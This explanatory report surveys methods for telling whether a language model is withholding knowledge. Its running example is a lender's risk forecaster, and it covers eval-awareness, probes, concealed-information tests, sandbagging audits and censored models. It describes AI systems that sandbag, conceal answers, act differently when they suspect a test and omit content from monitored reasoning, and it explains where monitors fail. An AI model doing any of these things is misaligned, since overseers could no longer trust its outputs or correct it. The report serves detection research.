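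### When the model suspects a test

A model might recognise any of these reruns as a test. If it withholds from the credit committee, it might then go on withholding, or it might answer honestly until the test seems to be over.

Recent findings from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) make this a serious objection. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators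 were reading it. OpenAI found in its own tests that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

Written reasoning may also reveal less than it used to. AISI found that newer models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Newer models also depend less on writing their reasoning down. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before were limited to problems that would take about six minutes. The nine models in Li and colleagues' study are all older than the ones AISI tested, so current models may feign ignorance more convincingly.

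But a model that notices a test doesn't always act differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models working as agents on long tasks with warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation measured made a substantial difference, and a wrong description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a correct one. This suggests that the word "exercise" may have little effect on the lender's system. It could matter more whether the system takes the exercise as a test of accuracy or of discretion about clients.

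The newest models may respond more strongly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment using a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%).

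Other evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another that treats recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities. But in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes an experiment in which a model's covert behaviour increased after such remarks were removed from its reasoning. Developers don't always publish the information needed to settle the question for their own models. Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company did not report the size or direction of the effect.

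The objection is more serious when the forecast stays the same than when it rises. If the model raises its forecast to 28% because it suspects a test, the lender has still learned that the model could see the danger. But if the forecast stays at 6%, the lender can't tell whether the model is ignorant or has noticed the test and is still withholding what it knows.

Asking the model whether it thought it was being tested won't settle this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer doesn't reveal what the model recognised while it was working on the original prompt. The lender can at least check whether its own changes make the model suspect a test. *Propensity Inference* (2026) does this for three Claude models by changing one feature of a scenario at a time, such as whether anyone oversees the model's actions, and measuring how each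 change affects the odds that the model mentions a test. If the model mentions a test much more often in the exercise version of the supplier's prompt, the lender should rewrite that version.

The lender can also make its reruns look more like ordinary work. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes testing a new model on the openings of real past conversations, with identifying details removed. Realistic prompts don't remove all suspicion, though. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of that method noted that models also mention tests when something unexpected happens, such as when a tool fails or somebody has edited a file since the model last read it. This can happen in real use too. The lender should therefore start a new session when it removes the note, so that the model can't compare the two versions of the file.

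A better safeguard is to run the experiment on live forecasts. For a few months, the lender's software could randomly name either the credit committee or an internal analyst as the reader in each prompt, while the committee continued to receive every forecast. The model would have no separate test to recognise, because every forecast would be part of its normal work. Random assignment would also stop riskier borrowers from ending up mostly in one group. If the model withheld from the committee, its forecasts for borrowers who had broken loan conditions would be lower when the prompt named the committee, but its forecasts for other borrowers would not. The lender would have to wait until enough borrowers had broken their conditions, and meanwhile keep using a model it didn't fully trust.

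## Reading the answer from the model's internal states

A system that withholds carefully could go undetected by both the consistency checks and the test with pairs of borrowers. But if it can still tell the true answer from the false ones, its internal states should reflect the difference, and researchers have tried to detect it there.

### How a probe works

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a token's list using the lists for the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for every token that could come next. These lists are the model's internal states, and the model computes them whether or not it writes out any reasoning.

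The most common kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each number in an internal state *h* by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*.

To build a probe for broken loan conditions, the lender could run the model on 1,000 borrowers' files, half of which record a breach, and save the internal state at the end of each prompt. A standard fitting procedure would then use 700 of the files to choose the weights and *b*, without changing the model, so that P is high for files with a breach and low for the others. The lender would keep the other 300 files to test the probe.

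A classifier more flexible than a linear probe might fit better, but it could work out the answer itself from raw facts in the internal states. For this reason, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, mainly used linear probes to study what models infer during games. They add that, like a linear probe, the model's own components begin by taking weighted sums of the internal state, so they can also read whatever the probe can.

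The lender needs access to the internal states, which the makers of closed models such as GPT-5 don't give customers. The lender would have to use a model with downloadable weights or persuade the developer to run the probe.

### Belief, output or wording

A probe's high accuracy shows that the internal states contain something that correlates with the label, but this may not be what the model believes. The probe could be detecting the wording of the text, for example. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small model lists of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. They made the false conclusions by changing one detail in true ones. A probe separated true from false with an AUC of 0.96. When they removed the premises, so that nobody could tell what followed, a probe still reached 0.82, because adding "not" to a sentence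 often makes it sound odd. The clearest evidence that the model did use the premises came from false conclusions that swapped the roles of two things but kept the same words. For these, the AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so the model must have used them.

The same researchers also tested probes on conclusions written by the models themselves. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. These models mostly failed by writing fragments, which anyone could see without a probe.

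A probe may also read the answer the model is about to give. If the lender trains it on honest answers, the model's belief and its output are the same in every example, so the training doesn't determine which one the probe reads. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines this problem with a game in which models answer an ally truthfully and a rival falsely. When a model was deceiving the rival, probes trained on its answers to the ally still read the true value in its middle layers but gave the reverse in later layers.

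Even with a fixed probe at a fixed layer, the probe's reading can follow the model's output. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers to factual questions and kept it unchanged as the conversation continued. In one small model, the reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. The model's belief may have changed, or the probe may have been tracking the answer all along.

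A probe can also go wrong by detecting the model's instructions instead of a lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a check in which the researchers inserted replies that gave no answer, so there was no lie to detect. Probes could still detect from the internal states whether the model had been told to deceive. A lender that trained a probe on forecasts for the credit committee and forecasts labelled as exercises might similarly end up with a probe that only detects the word "committee".

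To test whether a probe reads belief, researchers need cases where they know what the model believes and its output differs from that belief. *Telling FIBS* (2026) first asks each question ten times in a neutral setting and keeps it only if the model gives the same answer every time. It then adds a hint towards another answer and runs that prompt up to 16 times, to collect both honest and changed answers to identical wording. But the hint can also change the model's belief, and then the changed answer would be sincere. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applies a similar consistency rule to five answers, and discards any question that the model gets wrong under ordinary instructions.

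Neither rule carries over easily to a forecast. The 6% forecast for the supplier varies between runs even when the model is honest, and no answer key gives the right probability. A probe trained on true and false statements may also respond to how likely a statement sounds, a risk that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges for its own probes. For a supplier with steady revenue, "will miss a payment" may sound unlikely whatever is in the note.

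*Did you lie?* (2026) applies a probe to the model's reply to a follow-up question rather than to its original answer. The researchers asked the model whether it had lied in its last message, and applied the probe at the point where it answered yes or no. The median balanced accuracy, which gives honest and deceptive cases equal weight, was 0.82. Asking whether the model had been honest, or whether the answer was truthful, gave 0.79, and the best wording differed between models.

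### Lykken's test for concealed knowledge

Police face a similar difficulty with lie detectors. A direct question such as "Did you do it?" alarms innocent suspects as well as guilty ones, so a strong bodily reaction proves little. In a 1959 paper reprinted by the American Polygraph Association (1978), the psychologist David Lykken proposed testing for recognition instead. The examiner asks where the thief hid the stolen object and reads out several places. Someone who knows it was in the locker should react more strongly to "in the locker" than to "on the coat rack", while no option should stand out to anyone else.

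Lykken divided 49 students at random into four groups. One group acted out a murder and a theft, one only the murder, one only the theft, and one neither. An interrogator who didn't know the groups then read each student six multiple-choice questions about each crime and measured the skin's electrical response, which increases with sweating. The students didn't have to answer. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012) reports that this method identified 88% of the guilty students and none of the innocent ones.

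The decoys make false accusations unlikely. With five options per question, an innocent person has a one-in-five chance of reacting most strongly to the true detail. The chance of doing so on at least four questions out of six is 1.7%.

The test has missed more guilty people in real investigations. Ben-Shakhar describes two studies of Israeli police cases. The test wrongly identified 2% of innocent suspects and missed 42% of guilty ones in the first study, and 5% and 20% in the second. The examiners had asked each suspect only two or so questions, and had just given another polygraph test that may have dulled the suspects' reactions.

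Japan is the only country that routinely uses the Concealed Information Test, about 5,000 times a year. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019) describes a trial in which 36 Japanese examiners judged recordings from 152 people without knowing who had acted out a crime. The examiners called a fifth of the cases inconclusive. In the rest, they correctly classified 86% of the people who had acted out a crime and 95% of those who hadn't.

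Even a correct result shows only that the person recognises the detail. A suspect may have heard it from the police, picked it up from a rumour or guessed it, and Japanese courts consider these explanations. Ben-Shakhar cites an experiment with innocent people who had learned the details of a crime. Asking about their own actions instead reduced false accusations, but the test still wrongly identified half of them as guilty. Guilty people can also interfere with the test by biting their tongues or recalling exciting memories when they hear the decoys.

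A weak reaction is also ambiguous, especially when the police don't know the answer themselves. Japanese examiners sometimes read out a list of areas where a missing weapon might be. If the suspect reacts to none of them, the examiner can conclude only that the suspect doesn't recognise any area on the list, according to *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012).

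### The same test inside a model

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts Lykken's method by measuring a model's internal states instead of sweat. Dingeto gives the model a question with its answer options, usually four, and records the internal state *x* at the last token of each option.

The first step uses questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything. For each question, Dingeto subtracts the average state of the wrong options from the state of the correct one, then averages the differences over all the questions:

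*w* = average of (*x* for the correct option − mean *x* for the wrong options).

Dingeto calls *w* the recognition direction. The options in a question share the same context, so the subtraction removes much of what they have in common and leaves what tends to distinguish correct answers. To test a new question, Dingeto multiplies each option's state by *w*, number by number, and adds up the products. Dingeto takes the option with the highest total to be the one the model recognises.

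The warning flag compares this option with the model's actual answer:

*D* = score of the most recognised option − score of the option given.

Suppose the four options score 2.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the model gives the first, *D* is 0. If it gives the third, *D* is 1.8, and the model may be concealing an answer. *D* should stay small when the model recognises none of the options, because their scores should be close together. For the flag, Dingeto calculates *w* from a copy of the model made before anyone trained it to underperform.

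Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. Reading the models' internal states recovered the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. On questions the models didn't know, it picked the correct option 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

With two options, a probe can find the truth by detecting the model's wrong answer and reversing it. A simpler probe scored 0.985 this way, but its score fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The recognition direction passed the same test, which suggests that it doesn't rely on this shortcut. With four options, the shortcut isn't enough, because ruling out the model's wrong answer still leaves three candidates.

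Dingeto also checked whether models use this direction. Adding it to the internal states of a wrong option made one model, Gemma 2 9B, choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The direction therefore has some influence on the answer.

For the lender, the most important comparison is between wrong answers to questions the model could answer and wrong answers to questions it couldn't. Dingeto counted a question as known only if the earlier copy answered it correctly in every rotation of the options.

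| Model | AUC from internal states | AUC from behaviour alone | AUC from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by Dingeto to answer correctly only after a trigger | 0.72 | 0.65 | not reported |
| Locked by other researchers behind a password | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Impaired by other researchers with a method called circuit-breaking | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

These scores show a real difference between ignorance and concealment, but the detectors would still make many errors. If both groups' values of *D* followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unknown questions would catch about 20% of concealed answers at an AUC of 0.72, and 54% at 0.89. If one in ten of the lender's misses involved withholding and the rest ignorance, a flag would be correct about 31% of the time with the weaker detector and 55% with the stronger one.

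Behaviour worked nearly as well as internal states for the second and third models because those models gave their wrong answers with low confidence. In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, Dingeto compared concealed answers with honest ones. As the model gave its wrong answers more confidently, the AUC from behaviour fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the AUC from internal states stayed near 0.95. A probe is therefore most useful when a system gives misleading answers with high confidence.

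Dingeto then applied unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget chosen content. Recognition fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never been able to answer. When the unlearning covered only cybersecurity, recognition fell to 0.34 in that subject but remained at 0.68 in biology. Earlier research that Dingeto cites found that brief retraining can restore much of what unlearning seemed to remove. A low reading may therefore mean only that the model can't currently use the information.

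The method can't tell erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, but this matters little to the lender, because the system can't use the information in either case. The need for an earlier copy is a bigger obstacle, because a lender that buys a finished model may not have one. If the model learned to withhold during its original training, every available copy might withhold too. The method also needs a list of candidate answers, though Dingeto had some success on factual questions with lists built from a model's own repeated answers (an AUC of 0.78). A model can also be trained to defeat the test.

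Every model in the table underperformed because someone had trained or modified it to do so. None was an honest model that had the right answer internally but failed to give it, so the results don't show whether the flag can tell withholding apart from this kind of failure.

### An answer already visible in the output scores

Villuri and colleagues' small model is an example of that missing case. It had 0.6 billion parameters, and nobody had trained it to hide anything. Given 1,200 conclusions, half true and half false, it answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet the probe separated the true conclusions from the false ones with an AUC of 0.96. The researchers tested the probe on each of 30 logical structures after training it on the other 29, so its score couldn't come from having been trained on the same argument.

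The information was also in the model's output scores, which can be read without a probe, so such a large gap need not mean concealment. Before answering, the model scores both "YES" and "NO" and gives the answer with the higher score. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the "NO" score from the "YES" score. The difference was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, which is why the model never said "NO". But it was usually larger for true conclusions than for false ones, and it separated the two with an AUC of 0.89.

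The model was thus applying the wrong threshold to a good ranking. When Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold from zero to about 2.9, which they had fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, because it re-centered the scores near zero and mostly preserved their ranking.

They distinguish three regimes for a model whose answers carry no information.

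| Regime | Ranking by output scores | Ranking by probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Good | Good | Correct the threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Good | Read the internal states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | None from reading the model |

"Concealed" here means only that the information doesn't reach the output scores, not that the model has a policy of hiding it. Under the definitions used for the lender, the first two regimes are both unexpressed knowledge unless the gap also depends on who is asking or what is at stake. Villuri and colleagues found little concealed information. The probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than that of the output scores in the smallest model, and only about 0.01 higher in the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

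A maze task was used to check that the method doesn't find hidden knowledge everywhere. The model reads a list of moves by an ant on a grid and has to judge whether the ant ends at a given position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone didn't reveal the answer. The small model again said "YES" every time. On paths of four to six moves, the output scores reached an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which is consistent with the model being unable to follow the path. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, so the model had apparently worked out part of the answer. A linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, so a low probe score doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

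The lender can use the same idea without access to the model by looking at how the supplier ranked among other borrowers. Suppose the system gave all 500 borrowers between 1% and 7%, and the supplier's 6% was among the 20 highest. Then the system did identify the supplier as unusually risky, and its main fault was that its forecasts were too low overall. A correction fitted to past forecasts would have raised the 6%. But if the system ignored or withheld news of broken loan conditions, the affected borrowers would rank too low, and applying the same correction to every forecast would not change their rank.

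### What models infer during games

Games can test whether a model can work out something that nobody has told it, which a probe for a known fact doesn't, because a player has to infer what the opponent is hiding. Sobotka and colleagues studied three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, in three games. In one, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed but unknown strategy. The other two were a form of poker and The Chameleon, in which one player has to bluff because everybody else knows a secret word.

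The researchers trained probes to estimate hidden facts, such as the opponent's card, from the model's internal state just before it moved. They also asked the model to state the same facts, and the probes were more accurate than its answers in four cases out of five. The exception was the secret word, for which they had to use a cruder way of reading the internal states.

Part of this advantage may arise because the researchers trained the probes on many games with known answers, while the models had to answer the question without any such training. Some of the gap could therefore come from a systematic error in the stated answers that a simple correction would remove, like the misplaced threshold in Villuri and colleagues' model.

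The models also made poor use of what they had inferred. In the two-action game, the best response to the strategy the probe decoded would have raised the model's expected score in about 95% of games. The models would also have done better by acting on their own stated estimates. This gap between internal information and behaviour appeared even though the models had every incentive to win, so such a gap is weak evidence of withholding.

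Accuracy fell as the inference required more steps. In the easiest version, the prompt described two types of opponent, and the model had to match the observed moves to one of them. The larger models' accuracy was above 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It fell below 0.65 when each type played differently in two kinds of round. In the hardest version, the model first had to work out from the payoffs how each type would play, and accuracy was sometimes close to chance. The versions also differed in other ways, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.

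The supplier's case requires a similar chain of inference, from the broken condition to the frozen overdraft to the missed payment. If a probe for the missed payment finds nothing, the model may still represent the broken condition without connecting it to the missed payment.

### An event that has not happened yet

Lykken's guilty students had hidden the stolen object in the locker themselves. The lender's system made its forecast before the borrower missed the payment, so it could not recognise the event from memory.

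Tests for knowledge of planned attacks are the nearest human equivalent. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024) asked students to imagine belonging to a terrorist group and showed half of them where the group would plant a roadside bomb. The students then watched a dot move along the road on a map. As it passed the spot, the informed students sweated more and breathed less than the others, and these responses distinguished the two groups with AUCs of about 0.7. Searching the quarter of the road around the point that drew each informed student's strongest skin response would have found the bomb about 45% of the time.

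The attack lay in the future, but the plan already existed and the informed students had seen it. Wolsink and colleagues also chose an unlikely spot so that uninformed students wouldn't react to it as a plausible guess. A forecaster, however, has to find the plausible outcome. If a model showed strong recognition of "the supplier will miss a payment", the recognition might come from having read the note or just from general knowledge that suppliers of this kind often run short of cash.

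The lender should therefore test for the note separately from the event. It could restore the original prompt and ask which condition the supplier broke, listing the true one alongside others that banks commonly set, then ask about other details such as the date. If the internal states pick out the true details while the system answers that there was no breach, the system had the information and contradicted it. With the note removed, the internal states should pick out the true details no more often than chance. Dingeto tested mainly facts that models had learned in training, so the lender would first need to check that the method works for facts in a prompt. Even then, a positive result would show only that the model had taken in the note, not that it had inferred what the breach implied.

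The lender could train a probe to predict the event itself, using past borrowers labelled by whether they missed a payment. But the probe might make an inference that the model hasn't. Suppose a third of borrowers who broke a condition miss a payment, against 3% of the rest. A probe that detects only the broken condition would learn to give those borrowers about a 33% chance of missing a payment, even if the model had never connected the two.

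Sobotka and colleagues checked for this by training the same simple kind of predictor directly on the information in the prompt. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past moves. It stayed near chance on the opponent's type, so the model must have done some of the inference there. The lender could run the same check with a list of facts from each file, such as debts, earnings and any breach. If a predictor using that list matches the probe, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence of what the model itself concluded. The probe in Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting study can't provide that evidence, because it estimated the chance that the model's own answer was right.

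The lender could also train the probe to predict the model's own estimates instead of outcomes, using forecasts for borrowers where the model has no apparent reason to withhold, and then apply it to the supplier. If the probe read 30% when the model stated 6%, the lender would have a reason to investigate. However, the model's estimate and its stated number would be the same in the training examples, so the probe might learn to read the number the model is about to state rather than its estimate. To check for this, the lender would need forecasts in which the two are known to differ, and it can get those only from a model deliberately made to conceal what it knows.

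## Testing the methods on models known to conceal

Suppose a detector flags the supplier's forecast and 20 of the lender's other missed forecasts. The lender can't tell how many flags are right, because nobody knows in which cases the system was withholding. To measure a detector's errors, researchers need models whose concealment they can establish by other means, and honest models to measure how often it raises a false alarm.

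Researchers usually create the concealing models themselves. In one common method, password-locking, they train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a particular string of text. If the model's score rises when they supply the string, and the string doesn't help with the task, the model must already have had the ability. Such a model fits the definition of withholding because its answers depend systematically on something unrelated to the question.

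A model trained to conceal something may not be lying. *Did you lie?* surveyed seven families of publicly available models that researchers had trained to conceal something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model may just have learned to give wrong answers when a password is absent, in which case a probe for signs of lying might have nothing to detect. Proving that a model believes the hidden answer is itself a form of lie detection, so these tests tend to include only concealment that someone can already detect in at least one setting.

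### Improving a score and proving concealment

If a method raises a model's score from 50% to 70%, the model may have been holding back, or it may have been honest and improved because the method showed it the expected format, taught it something new, or drew out a skill that the original prompt didn't. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is measured against what the model is capable of, which the tester may not know.

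Someone who only wants the model's best work doesn't need to know why its performance improved. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* found that combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, could reliably restore the performance of sandbagging models even when the supervisors were weaker than the models. But The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* notes that the study's tests don't distinguish honest failure from deliberate sabotage. The lender needs that distinction to explain a missed forecast. The distinction also matters because, according to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a model that sandbags may deceive people in other ways too.

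### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a blind test of whether investigators can tell withholding from ignorance. The researchers came from AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. Another team of three or four investigators had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tasks. The tasks covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, computer security and tic-tac-toe.

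The investigators knew nothing about how the other team had trained the models, but they had the weights, so they could examine internal states and change any prompt. They could also compare each model with a small model they knew to be honest. To win, they had to give each concealing model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest model at most 50%.

They first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. They then had another 80 hours when they could also train the models. The table shows the probability they assigned to each model sandbagging.

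| Model | Truth | After 160 hours | After 80 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Concealing on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Concealing on the security task only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

After the first stage, the investigators were right only about Oak. They had flagged all three honest models and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. After the second stage, they were right about Cedar and Maple but had changed their minds about Oak. They probably exaggerated some of the probabilities they reported, because under the rules an accusation counted as correct only if they gave it a probability of at least 90%.

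Five models are too few to show that the investigators did worse than chance. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time, and two or fewer right half the time. The investigators' high confidence in their mistakes is more troubling, given that they had much better access than most outside evaluators get.

Reading transcripts misled the investigators because almost anything can look suspicious to someone searching for concealment. One AI tool suggested that Baobab, which scored 49.9% on the science questions, was aiming for a score that looked neither weak nor strong. Yew was a copy of the small model that the investigators trusted, altered only to appear larger. They were still suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, because they expected a larger model to do better. The lender's staff could make the same mistake with the supplier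 if they assume that a capable system must have understood the note.

The investigators also tried 16 standing instructions, including some with no obvious relevance, such as Bible verses. They expected these to help the concealing models most, but honest models often improved as much. Cedar improved less than Yew. Different honest models responded to different prompts, so the investigators couldn't rely on the trusted model to judge how much improvement was normal. The lender therefore can't treat a change in the forecast under new instructions as suspicious until it knows how much they change honest models' forecasts.

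Probes gave the best evidence in the first stage, but the investigators didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The team had trained the probes on statements made under instructions to be honest or dishonest. The probes gave unusually high readings for Cedar on many tasks, and later analysis found that these readings fell when Cedar received its password. However, the probes also reacted to Baobab's harmless habit of using double negatives. Maple's readings looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not with a larger, more varied one.

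The investigators did avoid relying on a faulty probe, because they checked each one on a model they had told to underperform. The readings from Oak's probe didn't rise as Oak's performance fell, so they disregarded that probe. Later analysis confirmed that it could not detect Oak's concealment. The lender could run the same check by telling its system to ignore broken loan conditions and seeing whether the probe responds.

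### Training on one correct demonstration

In the second stage, the investigators took a transcript of a stronger model solving one problem from a task, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version whose score improved most. Taylor and colleagues found that a single demonstration restored full performance in both concealing models. The investigators caught Cedar this way, but they ran out of time to try the method on the security task, where it later raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

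Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning questions. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstration. Keeping only the best version also favours gains that are partly due to luck.

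The size of the gain from training doesn't show how much a model was hiding either. Oak's password raised its security score by only 13 points, so most of the gain must have come from something else.

The investigators hoped that a demonstration from one task would reveal concealment on others. A science demonstration raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the security task and 41 points on tic-tac-toe. But a programming demonstration also raised the trusted model's score on reasoning questions by 10 points, and demonstrations from other tasks barely raised Oak's score. A forecaster that leaves out only broken loan conditions would resemble Oak.

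The lender could train a copy of its system on one past borrower's file, paired with a forecast that takes a broken loan condition into account. If the copy's forecast for the supplier then rises from 6% to 30%, the training may have stopped the copy from withholding, or it may have taught an ignorant system that broken conditions matter. Training on a different kind of evidence, such as a lost customer, wouldn't teach the copy about broken conditions, but it also might not change a system that withholds only what it knows about them. The lender also doesn't know what the correct forecast for the past borrower would have been. If it chose 95% just because that borrower went on to miss a payment, it could teach the copy to be too pessimistic.

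How well other tests work also depends on how a model underperforms. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) proposed adding random noise to a model's weights, since this might disrupt concealment more than ability, and called the resulting improvement a reliable signal of concealment. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this test, dividing each model's best accuracy under noise by its ordinary accuracy. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were concealing ability and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. It was typically about 2 for models that researchers had simply told to underperform.

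*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a statistical test to check whether a model's pattern of answers fits its overall score. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of honest models, the test caught 28 of 31 runs in which models underperformed on targeted questions, but only 11 of 31 in which they underperformed uniformly. Uniform underperformance is harder to detect because the answers resemble those of a weaker honest model.

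### Looking for traces in unrelated text

An overseer may not know what a model is hiding. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, tested whether concealment leaves traces in a model's writing about other topics. They instructed or trained models to hide one topic, such as athletes or wars, unless the user supplied a password. They then had the models write short stories and used a classifier to try to identify which stories came from concealing models.

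On models with about 7 to 12 billion parameters, the classifiers were 98% accurate when researchers had trained the models to conceal, and 63% accurate when they had only instructed them to. Guessing would score 50%. Ten computer science graduate students judged stories from one of these models and scored 70% on trained concealment and 64% on instructed concealment, so the classifiers had a clear advantage only in the trained case. On the instructed cases, the students agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance.

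Trained concealment was probably easy to detect because the training had damaged the models' writing. Their stories were less fluent and more repetitive, averaging 228 different three-word sequences, compared with 314 for models that were instructed to conceal. A classifier that detects this damage might also flag an honest model that had been trained badly for some other purpose.

Ashok and colleagues also tested the classifiers on models and topics they hadn't seen in training. Accuracy on trained concealment stayed above 95%, but the classifiers usually failed to detect instructed concealment. For Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, they did no better than guessing, even when trained on stories from the same model. They gave every story the same label, and using a larger classifier didn't help.

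The missing traces in larger models may reflect better instruction-following more than skill at hiding things, although the paper's subtitle calls these models "better knowledge concealers". A story about a dragon gives a model no reason to mention athletes, so a model that follows the instruction precisely should write the story normally. *Did you lie?* tested four detectors on actual lies and found the opposite trend. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

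Those lies were also responses to instructions. When *Did you lie?* tested models trained to conceal, the median balanced accuracy of the three detectors that didn't read the written reasoning fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. A judge model that did read it reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only the trained models' responses whose reasoning showed a clear sign of the hidden belief. Trained concealment was therefore easier than instructed concealment to detect from unrelated stories but harder to detect from the lies themselves, so a detector's score on one kind of concealment is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

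### Concealment from a developer's ordinary training

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies models that Chinese developers had already trained to censor political topics, so the researchers did not have to make concealing models themselves. They mainly tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 32 and 8 billion parameters. When asked about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, these models often make false statements or refuse to answer, but they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have learned the facts.

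The test had 90 questions on 12 topics and more than 1,500 facts that answers might include. For example, one question asked for symbols that people in China use to remember Tiananmen Square, and the facts included candles and the image of Tank Man. GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, supplied the facts, and another model checked them. The table shows how often the Qwen models' answers contained at least one falsehood and what share of the facts an average answer mentioned.

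| Method | Answers with a falsehood (32B / 8B) | Facts mentioned (32B / 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 37% / 45% | 45% / 14% |
| Instruction to be honest or neutral | 35% / 36% | 57% / 17% |
| Training on honest answers about other subjects | 33% / 37% | 55% / 52% |
| Truthful answers about other subjects in the prompt | 21% / 48% | 72% / 34% |
| Unusual prompt format | 17% / 29% | 54% / 29% |
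| Uncensored model, for comparison | 4% | 82% |

Asking for honesty hardly reduced falsehoods in the larger model. It reduced them in the smaller one, but that model's refusals rose from 18% to 35%. Examples of truthful answers worked well on the larger model, while honesty training led the smaller one to reveal far more facts. No method removed all the falsehoods, though the uncensored model's 4% falsehood rate suggests that zero was not a realistic target.

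The best prompt-based methods also worked on much larger models. In DeepSeek-R1, an unusual prompt format reduced the share of answers containing a falsehood from 38% to 6%.

These gains are better evidence of hidden knowledge than those in the auditing game, because none of the methods gave the models information about the censored topics. When Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten answers to each question, honesty training raised the share of facts that the smaller model got right from 26% to 73%. Putting random conversations in the prompt also helped, so some methods may have worked by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the models more willing to be honest.

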